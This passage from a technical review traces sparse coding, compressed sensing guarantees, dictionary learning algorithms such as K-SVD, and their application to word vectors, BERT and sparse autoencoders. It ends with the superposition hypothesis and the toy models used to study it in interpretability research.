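Coherence is easy to compute but gives very cautious guarantees. In a dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions, μ cannot be much smaller than 1/√m, so the condition never covers more than roughly √m/2 nonzero weights. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both algorithms on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. The dictionary's spark guaranteed that any solution with up to 50 nonzero weights was the unique sparsest one, but its coherence of 0.424 guaranteed recovery only of solutions with a single nonzero weight. In practice, both algorithms recovered solutions with up to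 26. Matching pursuit did slightly better than basis pursuit when the nonzero weights were drawn from a bell curve, but not when they were all +1 or −1.

### Restricted isometry and the number of measurements

The coherence bound is weak because it considers atoms only two at a time and assumes the worst case, in which all their overlaps add up. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candès and Tao (2004) considered larger sets of atoms at once while studying how to correct errors in transmitted messages. If a sender encodes a message with more numbers than necessary and a few of them arrive corrupted, the list of errors is sparse. The receiver can cancel out the message, leaving the equation x = Df, where f is the list of errors.

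Their restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖f‖²

holds for every f with at most s nonzero entries. If the atoms were perpendicular and of length 1, Df would always be exactly as long as f, and δₛ would be zero. An overcomplete dictionary cannot achieve this for all f, but it can come close for sparse f. The atoms then behave almost as if they were perpendicular, as long as only a few are active.

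If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, the data determine any f with k nonzero entries, because two such vectors differ in at most 2k places and the left-hand inequality prevents D from sending their difference to zero. Minimising the L1 norm is guaranteed to find f under a somewhat stricter condition. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, it is enough for δ₂ₖ to be at most 0.41, and recovery is then also stable under noise.

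Checking this property directly would mean examining an astronomical number of sets of atoms. Researchers avoid this by choosing D at random and proving that a random D almost certainly has the property, provided that

m ≥ C · k · log(n/k)

for some constant C. One often sees this as m = Ω(k log(n/k)), which means that m is at least a constant times k log(n/k). With n = 10,000 and k = 20, the expression 20 · log(500) comes to about 124, using natural logarithms, and the constant multiplies this figure. Doubling the number of unknowns to 20,000 would add only about 14. Shi and colleagues quote the same expression for the width that a network layer needs.

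Counting the possible positions of the nonzero entries suggests where the logarithm comes from. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 entries are nonzero takes about 205 bits, a number that grows roughly as k log(n/k), and a measurement with limited precision can supply only a limited number of bits. This argument fails when measurements are perfectly precise, which is why the spark allowed 40 measurements to suffice. The expression k log(n/k) describes how many random measurements L1 minimisation needs, but it is not a lower limit for every method.

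Candès and Tao could prove recovery only for vectors much sparser than those they recovered in experiments. With half as many measurements as unknowns, their theorem covered vectors with at most 0.023% of entries nonzero. In their experiments, L1 minimisation recovered vectors with up to about 17% nonzero. They called their bounds "overly pessimistic". The gap remained in 2009, when *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* described the region where recovery works as much larger than the region that restricted isometry covers.

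### The sharp transition between success and failure

Experiments showed that as the number of random measurements grows, L1 minimisation goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a narrow range, which none of these guarantees had predicted. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) dates the observation to early 2005 and credits it to Donoho, working alone and with Tanner. Donoho and Tanner later found that the kind of random matrix makes little difference to where the transition occurs.

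When m is much smaller than n, the transition lies near

m = 2k · log(n/m)

For 10,000 unknowns and 20 nonzero weights, this gives about 164 measurements, so the constant multiplying 124 is roughly 1.3. The 164 measurements are about four times the 40 that would suffice if one could search exhaustively, but still less than 2% of the number of unknowns.

In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) explained why the change is so abrupt. L1 minimisation fails if one can move away from the true f without changing Df or increasing the L1 cost. The moves that leave Df unchanged form a flat subspace of n − m dimensions, and the moves that do not increase the cost form a cone with its tip at f. Recovery succeeds when the subspace and the cone meet only at the tip. In the three-atom example, the moves that leave Df unchanged are the multiples of (1, 1, −√2). A step from (0, 0, √2)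 in either direction along this line increases the cost, so recovery succeeds.

Two randomly oriented subspaces of n-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at the origin if their dimensions add up to n or less. If the sum is greater, they must share a line. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that cones behave in nearly the same way when a number called the statistical dimension is used in place of ordinary dimension. The cone around a sparser f is narrower and has a smaller statistical dimension. A random D gives the subspace a random orientation, so recovery becomes likely once m exceeds the cone's statistical dimension.

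The change spans about √n measurements. As n grows with m and k held at fixed fractions of it, this range becomes a smaller fraction of n. Amelunxen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of k and m, with 100 unknowns and again with 600. They compared their prediction with the results for 100 unknowns, and it matched the line where half the trials succeeded almost perfectly.

All of this depends on D being random or behaving as if it were. A dictionary designed for another purpose, or learned in training, could perform better or much worse.

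### Learning the dictionary

In dictionary learning, D is unknown too. The data vectors are the columns of a table X, and their weights are the columns of a table F. The task is to find D and F such that X ≈ DF, with at most k nonzero entries in each column of F. Bruckstein and colleagues credit Olshausen and Field's work as the first study of this problem, and describe later algorithms as extensions of Olshausen and Field's method. Dictionary learning in signal processing is therefore a documented borrowing from neuroscience.

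Aharon, Elad and colleagues, in *K-SVD*, list compression and feature extraction among the uses of such sparse descriptions. Their algorithm and an older one, MOD (the method of directions), alternate between updating the weights and updating the atoms, as Olshausen and Field's did. Both can start with a dictionary of n randomly chosen data vectors, scaled to length 1. They then hold the dictionary fixed and run a pursuit algorithm on every data vector to get a table of weights F. They differ in how they update the dictionary.

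MOD holds all the weights fixed and solves for the whole dictionary at once by least squares:

D = XFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹

MOD directly computes the dictionary with the smallest error for the current weights, whereas Olshausen and Field had changed each atom slightly. It can then rescale the atoms, and it repeats the pursuit and dictionary stages until the result stops improving.

K-SVD updates the atoms one at a time, along with their weights:

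1. Choose an atom and collect the data vectors that currently use it.
2. Subtract from each of these vectors the contributions of all the other atoms. What remains is the part that the chosen atom has to account for.
3. Find the single direction that fits these remainders best, using a standard matrix technique called the singular value decomposition (SVD). This direction becomes the new atom, and the amount of it in each remainder becomes the new weight.
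4. Go on to the next atom. After updating them all, return to the pursuit stage.

Suppose two data vectors use an atom and the remainders are (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both lie along the same line, so the new atom is (2, 1)/√5, and its weights are √5 and 2√5. The update excludes vectors that did not use the atom, so their weights for it remain zero and the codes stay sparse. Updating atoms and weights together also makes the algorithm converge considerably faster. The name refers to K-means, a common method of sorting data into K clusters. If every vector may use only one atom, with a weight of 1, the procedure reduces to K-means and each atom is the average of a cluster.

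Neither algorithm is guaranteed in general to find the correct dictionary. The pursuit stage only approximates the solution to an NP-hard problem, and the alternation can converge to a wrong dictionary that no small change would improve.

### When the data allow only one dictionary

Even a perfect algorithm would be of little use if many dictionaries fitted the data equally well. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and scaling of its atoms. These two ambiguities are unavoidable, because the fit stays the same if we list the atoms in a different order, or double an atom and halve its weights.

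Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this can happen. They assume that each data vector is exactly Df, where f has at most k nonzero entries, and that no two such lists f produce the same data. The second assumption is the spark condition, which makes the weights recoverable when D is known and also helps to make D itself recoverable. Given enough suitable data, any other dictionary that rebuilds every vector from at most k atoms must be D with its atoms reordered and rescaled. Michal Aharon, Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had proved a similar theorem earlier, but with two assumptions that Hillar and Sommer did not need, namely that the other dictionary also met the spark condition and that its weights were suitably varied.

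The case k = 2 shows why such a theorem is plausible. Data vectors built from atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those built from atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes intersect in the line along atom 1. Knowing all the planes would let us find every atom this way. Three vectors with random weights almost never lie in a common plane unless they use the same two atoms, so three vectors for each pair of atoms are enough to identify the planes.

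In general, the theorem requires k + 1 random vectors for every combination of k atoms. For 10 atoms and k = 2 there are 45 combinations, so 135 vectors suffice. If the combinations arise at random instead of by design, Hillar and Sommer estimate that a 99% chance of success takes 100 times as many vectors, or 13,500. For 10,000 atoms and k = 20, even the designed set needs about 8 × 10⁶² vectors, more than any data set will ever contain.

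These numbers are sufficient, but Hillar and Sommer do not claim that they are necessary. In their computer experiments, dictionary learning succeeded with less data than the theorem requires, and with some noise. The theorem does not cover noise or vectors that use more than k atoms. It also requires every combination to occur, including combinations of atoms that the process behind the data might never produce. It applies to any algorithm that rebuilds the data sparsely, but does not establish that a particular algorithm will do so.

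Hillar and Sommer also showed that a correct dictionary need not look meaningful. They took patches of natural images, compressed each to half its size with a random matrix, and learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The atoms looked like noise, but when they correlated the learned weights with the original patches, the familiar edge-like filters reappeared. They concluded that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only criterion of success.

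Their interest in compressed data came from neuroscience. A brain area may have far more neurons than fibres leading out of it, so the receiving area would have to recover a sparse pattern from a compressed version without knowing how it was compressed. Agarwal, Stevenson and colleagues (2014) applied dictionary learning to electrical recordings from the hippocampus of moving rats, where each electrode picks up a mixture of many neurons. They found components that each corresponded to a place in the rat's surroundings, and could check this independently against the rats' known positions.

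### What is known and what is sought

Sparse coding, compressed sensing and dictionary learning start from different information and differ in how their answers can be checked. Sparse coding and dictionary learning overlap a good deal, and the table lists sparse coding as neuroscientists have used it.

| | Known | Sought | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding in neuroscience | Natural images x | Atoms D and neural activities f | Compare the atoms and activities with recordings from the brain |
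| Compressed sensing | Measurements x and the dictionary D, which engineers can often design | Weights f | Show that D meets a recovery condition, or test it on known f |
| Dictionary learning | Many data vectors x | Atoms D and the weights f for every vector | Test the algorithm on artificial data with known atoms, or find independent evidence about the real ones |

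## Sparse coding applied to word vectors and neural networks before 2022

Between 2010 and 2021, researchers applied sparse coding and dictionary learning to neural networks in two ways. Some trained networks to find sparse features in raw data such as images. Others used dictionary learning to work out what was in the vectors a model had already learned. Interpretability researchers later combined the two approaches, using a kind of network developed for raw data to decompose another network's activations.

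### Networks that learn sparse features

Sparse coding is slow, because every new input requires a separate optimisation. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, considered it too slow for many uses, such as real-time pattern recognition, and trained a network to approximate the result. One version of their network imitates ISTA, an algorithm that finds the weights f when the dictionary is known. ISTA matches every atom against the part of the data that the current weights leave unexplained, and adds a fraction of the match to that atom's weight. It then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Each round has the form

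f ← shrink(Wx + Sf)

where W and S are tables of numbers that follow from the dictionary. ISTA repeats this until the weights settle. The learned version, LISTA, runs only a few rounds and learns W, S and the amount of shrinkage from examples. Another version, modelled on an algorithm by Li and Osher, needed a tenth of that algorithm's computation to reach the same error, as Gregor and LeCun reported.

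Researchers call this approach amortised inference, because the network is trained once and then used for all later inputs. The table S also preserves some of the explaining away in Olshausen and Field's model, which earlier predictors of sparse codes had lacked. Researchers later studied LISTA as a fast solver in its own right. Moreau and Bruna (2016), for example, discussed it as a way to speed up ISTA by using the structure of a particular problem and its data.

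A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary rather than starting with a known one. Training adjusts both the encoder, which computes the hidden units, and the decoder, whose weights serve as the dictionary. Andrew Ng taught this design in *Sparse autoencoder*, his 2011 lecture notes for a course at Stanford University. His version penalises any hidden unit whose average activity over the training data differs from a small target value. On patches of images, the hidden units learn to detect edges, much as Olshausen and Field's atoms had.

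Later papers give different origins for the design. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) credits Ng's notes with introducing sparse autoencoders, while OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces them to work by Lee and others in 2007. Ng's notes therefore probably spread the idea rather than introduced it.

Ng's penalty controls how often each unit is active across many inputs, which neuroscientists would call lifetime sparseness. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) instead controlled population sparseness, or how many units are active for each input. Their network computes all the hidden activities, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. The method led to better classification on MNIST (handwritten digits) and NORB (photographs of toys) than several others, including denoising autoencoders and networks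 trained with dropout. Encoding was also very fast, so the method suited problems too large for conventional sparse coding.

Makhzani and Frey judged features by how much they helped a classifier, which a feature can do without making sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues cited them in 2023 for encouraging "disentanglement", the separation of distinct factors within a network's own units, and not as a source for their own sparse autoencoder. OpenAI's researchers adopted Makhzani and Frey's top-k rule in 2024.

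### Sparse codes for word vectors

The other line of work began with word vectors. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, based on the words that often appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, but the individual numbers are rarely interpretable, which is also the problem with polysemantic neurons.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues converted word vectors into longer vectors in which most entries are zero. Here, in the equation x ≈ Df, x is the original word vector and f is the new one. The data to be explained is therefore itself a representation, as it later was in interpretability research.

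Faruqui and colleagues explicitly borrowed from earlier work on sparse coding. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper as a reason to expect sparse, overcomplete codes to be easier to interpret, and a 2006 paper by Donoho and others as a reason to expect them to be stable under noise. They also tested interpretability with a word intrusion task, in which people see several words that score highly on one entry of the vector, along with one that doesn't belong, and have to pick out the intruder. The sparse vectors were more interpretable than the originals. Brian Murphy and others had already reported a similar benefit of sparsity in 2012.

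### Word senses in superposition

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, offered a theory of why word vectors should decompose in this way. They wrote that the senses of a word "reside in linear superposition" within its vector, which appears to be the first use of the term for word vectors. The word "tie", for example, can mean an article of clothing or a drawn match. Their claim was that

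v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, draw) + …

where each vector on the right is the one that the training program would have produced if somebody had marked every occurrence of "tie" with its sense.

The argument assumes that text moves from topic to topic, and that words whose vectors point in the direction of the current topic are more likely to appear. Under this model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average of the vectors of the surrounding words. If "tie" refers to clothing in 300 of its 400 occurrences and to a draw in the other 100, its average context is three quarters the average clothing context and one quarter the average sporting one. A linear transformation preserves these proportions, so α₁ is 0.75 and α₂ is 0.25. A sense that accounts for 2% of a word's uses likewise gets a weight of only 0.02, which noise could easily hide.

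Arora and colleagues tested this by merging words. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced every occurrence of either word with an invented one, and trained a vector for the invented word. The theory predicts this vector from the vectors of the two original words. For GloVe, the cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when about 90% of the vocabulary had been merged.

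Nobody knows the separate sense vectors of real words, so they estimated them from definitions and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. They then measured the angle between each word's vector and the space that its sense vectors span. The average cosine of this angle was between 0.72 and 0.76 for each of three kinds of word vector. For a word with three senses, a random vector in 300 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.1.

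Even if a word's vector is a sum of senses, those senses can't be identified from the vector alone, because infinitely many sums fit it. Arora and colleagues therefore considered all the words at once. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same contexts as "shoe" and "jacket", so a direction for clothing should help to rebuild all three vectors. They looked for a single dictionary with far fewer atoms than words, so that most atoms would have to be used by many words. They identified this as sparse coding, citing Olshausen and Field, and solved it with K-SVD. The vectors had 300 dimensions and came from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. The dictionary had about 2,000 atoms, and each word could use at most five.

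Arora and colleagues called the results atoms of discourse. The words nearest to one atom include "mitochondria", "membrane" and "cytoplasm", while another atom is close to "orchestra", "symphony" and "conductor". The five atoms for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom is a mistake, and they acknowledged that the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong. Allowing more than five atoms per word added more noise along with any extra senses.

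Arora and colleagues settled on 2,000 atoms by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close counterpart in another, and merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates produced one of about the same size. This is practical evidence of identifiability, which no theorem could have supplied here. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ suitably chosen vectors for 2,000 atoms taken five at a time, and the vocabulary had roughly 67,000 words. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the atoms are meaningful, and Arora and colleagues discarded about 100 that either had no words near them or contributed to a very large number of words.

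To test whether the atoms captured senses that people recognise, they devised a "police lineup" with 200 ambiguous words. The algorithm received a word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to identify the true ones, of which there were 3.5 on average. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, compared with about 18% and 20% for random choices. It performed about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers. However, the scoring also used the word's own vector, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in WordNet, so the result doesn't measure the atoms alone. On a standard test of grouping texts by word sense, the method scored higher than the strongest competitor on one measure and lower on the other.

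With 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, this was superposition in almost the later sense of the term. But a word2vec or GloVe vector is the same wherever the word appears, so it adds up senses that the word has on different occasions. The vector for "tie" includes both the garment and the draw, though "he straightened his tie" uses only the first. An activation vector in a language model belongs to a single occurrence of a token, and its features are supposed to be present together. A word vector has a sparse code because a word has few senses, while an activation vector has one because a token has only a few of all the properties that text can have.

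### From words to hidden layers

Gabriel Goh (2016), in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, applied the same idea to the activations of neural networks. He proposed treating an activation vector as an encoding of a simpler, sparse structure that dictionary learning could recover. Interpretability researchers describe their own work in similar terms. According to *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), Goh recovered interpretable features from a variational autoencoder, which compresses data and can generate new examples, and from an image-captioning system. The 2018 paper extended the approach to vectors representing whole sentences. It also objected that ordinary training does not ensure that vectors will be easy to decompose afterward.

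All these projects computed the sparse weights by optimisation. In *SPINE*, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) used a sparse autoencoder instead, and contrasted it with the matrix factorisation of Faruqui and colleagues. They added random noise to existing word vectors and trained the network to rebuild the originals through a layer of nonnegative hidden units. They cited Ng's notes for the architecture and, like Ng, penalised units whose average activity was too high, in addition to penalising reconstruction error. They also penalised activities far from both 0 and 1. *SPINE* used a sparse autoencoder to make another model's learned vectors interpretable about six years before *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the earlier work.

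One person who worked on word vectors seems to have brought the subject to interpretability. In 2020 Adly Templeton wrote an undergraduate thesis at Williams College, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, in which every dimension has a hint to its meaning. A related paper, *Word Equations* (2020), gives examples such as a vector for "carbon" that begins with 0.79 of "nitrogen" and 0.3 of "fossil". An Adly Templeton, presumably the same person, is the second author of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

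*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), with Olshausen as senior author, used sparse coding with nonnegative weights to decompose word vectors into "word factors". The factors also improved performance on analogy puzzles. In one published decomposition of "apple", the named factors make good sense (0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism" and 0.09 "dessert"), but the largest weight, 0.42, is for "other".

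### A dictionary for a transformer

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the closest forerunner of the later work on language models. Olshausen and LeCun were coauthors. Yun and colleagues studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 numbers. Like nearly all current language models, BERT is a transformer, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Yun and colleagues therefore expected information from the lower layers to persist in the higher ones, so they learned one dictionary for all the layers together.

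Their method derived directly from Olshausen and Field's. For each batch of 200 activation vectors, they found nonnegative sparse weights with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, and then improved the dictionary slightly. They reduced the influence of vectors from frequent words such as "the", which would otherwise have dominated. Training took 200,000 steps, or about two days on a single graphics card.

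To see where an atom mattered, they averaged its 1,000 largest weights at each layer. Atoms that peaked in early layers usually corresponded to one sense of a word. In the input layer, one such atom was active for "left" in any sense. By layer 4, it was active almost exclusively for the verb, as in "he left the room". A simple classifier that used only this atom's weight told the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, but the classifier's task was easier because it only had to find a cut-off for a single word.

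Other atoms formed in later layers and represented patterns that nobody had thought to look for. One responds to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Of the 200 words that activated it most in each layer, none fitted this description in layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another is active when a passage repeats itself, whatever its subject.

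Yun and colleagues also tested their interpretation of one atom by altering the text. The atom seemed to detect several adjectives in a row, and it had a weight of 9.5 on a phrase from an album review, "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". The weight fell to 8.2 with negative adjectives and 6.2 with neutral ones, and was 0 for an unrelated sentence. They regarded this as confirmation, but the neutral adjectives fit the grammatical pattern as well as the originals did, so the atom may partly represent the emotional language of reviews.

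An overcomplete dictionary, with more atoms than the vectors' 768 dimensions, would make this an early search for superposition in a language model. Bricken and colleagues described the dictionary as "undercomplete", and a later Anthropic paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, called it "non-overcomplete". Yun and colleagues wrote that the number of atoms is "typically" larger than the number of dimensions, "so that the representation is overcomplete", but neither the preprint nor the published version gives the number they used. The atoms in the published examples are numbered no higher than 322, which is consistent with a dictionary either smaller or larger than 768. Anthropic's researchers may have had other information, such as the released code, but the paper does not support their description.

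OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* wrongly lists Yun and colleagues among those who applied sparse autoencoders to language models. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that they used iterative optimisation instead.

### The other superposition

A paper from the same circle of researchers has "superposition" in its title but concerns something else. Brian Cheung, Olshausen and others showed in *Superposition of many models into one* (2019) how to store several complete models in a single set of weights. Each model has its own key, a list of numbers with one entry per input. In the simplest case the entries are random choices of +1 and −1. One multiplies each model's weights by its key and adds up the results. To use model k, one multiplies the input by key k before applying the combined weights, which gives

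y = W(k)x + ε

Every entry of key k multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying by key k a second time restores the weights of model k. The product of two different keys is another random list of signs, so the contributions of the other models largely cancel, leaving a small error ε.

This error resembles interference between features, since both arise from storing more things in a space than can be kept fully separate. But in this method an engineer chooses what to store and keeps the keys for retrieving it, whereas the superposition hypothesis concerns features that a network has packed together during training, for which the researcher has no keys. The shared title word and the overlap in authors are therefore poor evidence that one idea came from the other.

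### What the earlier work lacked

By 2021, researchers had applied overcomplete dictionaries and sparse autoencoders to word vectors, and dictionary learning to a transformer, but none of them had explained why a trained network would represent more features than it has neurons. Arora and colleagues came closest. Their theory explains why the senses of one word add up in its vector, but not how 300 dimensions can accommodate 2,000 directions or what determines the number of directions, which they found by experiment. Yun and colleagues based their hypothesis on an analogy with word vectors and on the way a transformer's layers add to one another. Neither group asked what a network gains when features overlap, or how rare features must be for that gain to outweigh the interference.

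The evidence was also limited. Yun and colleagues changed the text and observed the atoms, but did not test how changing an atom's weight affected BERT's output. Their experiments therefore indicate what the atoms respond to, but do not establish that BERT uses them. They analysed only a small number of atoms in detail, though they put their atoms on a public website to reduce the suspicion that they had selected the best ones. They used 40 million activation vectors, in 200,000 batches, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a one-layer model and reported that more data made the features easier to interpret.

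## The superposition hypothesis as a problem of sparse recovery

The superposition hypothesis began as a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated features. In the years up to 2020, Chris Olah and other researchers studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron at a time. Many neurons in its early layers detect something definite, such as a curve, while others are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues trace the hypothesis to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and others, which presented superposition as one of the most plausible explanations for polysemantic neurons.

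Mixed neurons were puzzling because a neuron is a natural place for a network to represent a feature. Each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own summed input, which makes the neuron axes special and encourages features to align with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Word vectors have no privileged basis, because one could rotate them all and adjust the weights that multiply them without changing the program's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of a word vector to mean anything.

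If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot all line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues cited two mathematical facts to make it plausible that a network could represent this many features. The first is that only m directions in m-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. The second, from compressed sensing, is that one can often recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Compressed sensing supported an idea that had come from looking at neurons, but it could not show that a network would learn to overlap its features, because in compressed sensing an engineer chooses the measurement matrix D, often at random.

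### The toy model

To test the hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to understand completely. They imagined a large network in which every feature has its own neuron, and asked whether a much narrower layer could store the activities of those neurons. In the notation used so far (the paper writes x for f and W for D), the experiment has four steps:

1. Generate a list f of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The paper cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 article as a precedent for assuming that natural features are sparse.
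2. Compress the list into an activation vector x = Df, which has only m entries.
3. Read the features back with f̂ = ReLU(Dᵀx + b). For each feature, this measures how well x matches the feature's own direction and adds a constant from the list b. The function ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.
4. Compute the loss Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and adjust D and b by gradient descent to reduce it.

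Importance represents how much a feature helps with the network's task. For example, a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds benefits more from detecting floppy ears than from detecting most other features.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose D = (1, −1), so that x = f₁ − f₂, and b = 0. The input (0.8, 0) gives x = 0.8. Multiplying x by each entry of D gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which is the original input. The network also recovers (0, 0.5) exactly. It fails only when both features are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives x = 0.3, and the network outputs (0.3, 0).

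Without the ReLU, the readout for (0.8, 0) would be (0.8, −0.8), so each feature would cause an error in the other whenever it was active. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Andrew Saxe and others to show what this means for linear networks in general. The loss is then roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. Representing more features than it has dimensions never lowers a linear network's loss. The network stores the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

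The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readings to zero, so interference that pushes a reading below zero causes no error when only one feature is active. Sparsity makes it usual for only one to be active. With 20 features that are each active 1% of the time, about 91% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. A negative b can also remove small positive interference, though it slightly lowers the correct readings.

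### Dropped, separate or overlapping

Networks trained with five features in two dimensions arranged them differently as the features became sparser. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, also overlapped more features as sparsity grew, starting with the less important ones.

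Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity of both features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on sparsity and relative importance, the network did not represent the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both in opposite directions. The researchers also calculated the loss of each solution directly. The best solution changes abruptly where two of these loss curves cross.

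Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main experiments. Redwood found that the boundaries between the regimes looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out b, and found a further regime. When both features are important and often active, the network may point them in the same direction and store something like their sum. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a network can drop features even when all are equally important. In this partial regime, the network represents more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out.

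Equal importance also produces the most striking geometry. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and computed each feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension that it has to itself. The shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they occupy | Share per feature |
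|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves as they repel one another. This is because, if the number of stored features is fixed and each direction has length 1, minimising interference amounts to spreading points over a sphere. In 30 dimensions the features split into small groups that are perpendicular to one another, so features in different groups do not interfere. Five features in three dimensions, for example, form a triangle and an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, rather than all five getting 3/5.

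Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their model, and later work supports that suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that Adam Scherlis and others, using a quadratic model, found a large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small shapes. A looser pattern may hold up better. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), by Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, the learned directions sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions that all overlap equally and as little as possible. Mathematicians had studied such frames long before anyone trained these networks.

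The networks represented features that tend to occur together differently from independent ones. They tended to give these features perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there was no room. If there was even less room, they merged a pair into one direction that represented their sum. They gave features that never occurred together opposite directions, where they interfered with each other least.

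Overlap might also explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If features overlap, many small changes to other features can add up to a large error in an important one. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This suggests that training a network to resist attacks, called adversarial training, should reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on small image classifiers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the classifiers' activations and estimated the number of features from how evenly the activity was spread over the latents. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small. When the task was simple and the network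 had spare capacity, it increased the number but still made the network more robust, so superposition may contribute to vulnerability but can't be the whole cause.

### Computing with overlapping features

Storing a feature is only useful if later layers can compute with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. One feature needs two neurons for this, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). A layer of 40 neurons could handle 20 features without any neuron being shared. They gave the network 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before.

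When the features were always active, every neuron represented a single feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At around 1%, the neurons for the most important features still represented one feature each, while others in the same layer were highly polysemantic. Researchers had seen a similar pattern in real image classifiers, and the superposition hypothesis was meant to explain it.

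One trick the network learned shows how a single neuron can help compute the outputs for two features. Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If A alone is active, with a value of 1, the neuron's activity is 2. It correctly contributes 1 to A's output, but it also contributes 4 to B's, when it should contribute 0. If B alone is active, with a value of −1, the neuron's activity is ½, and it contributes 1 to B's output and ¼ to A's. Almost all the interference is therefore A's effect on B's output. A second neuron strongly lowers B's output whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

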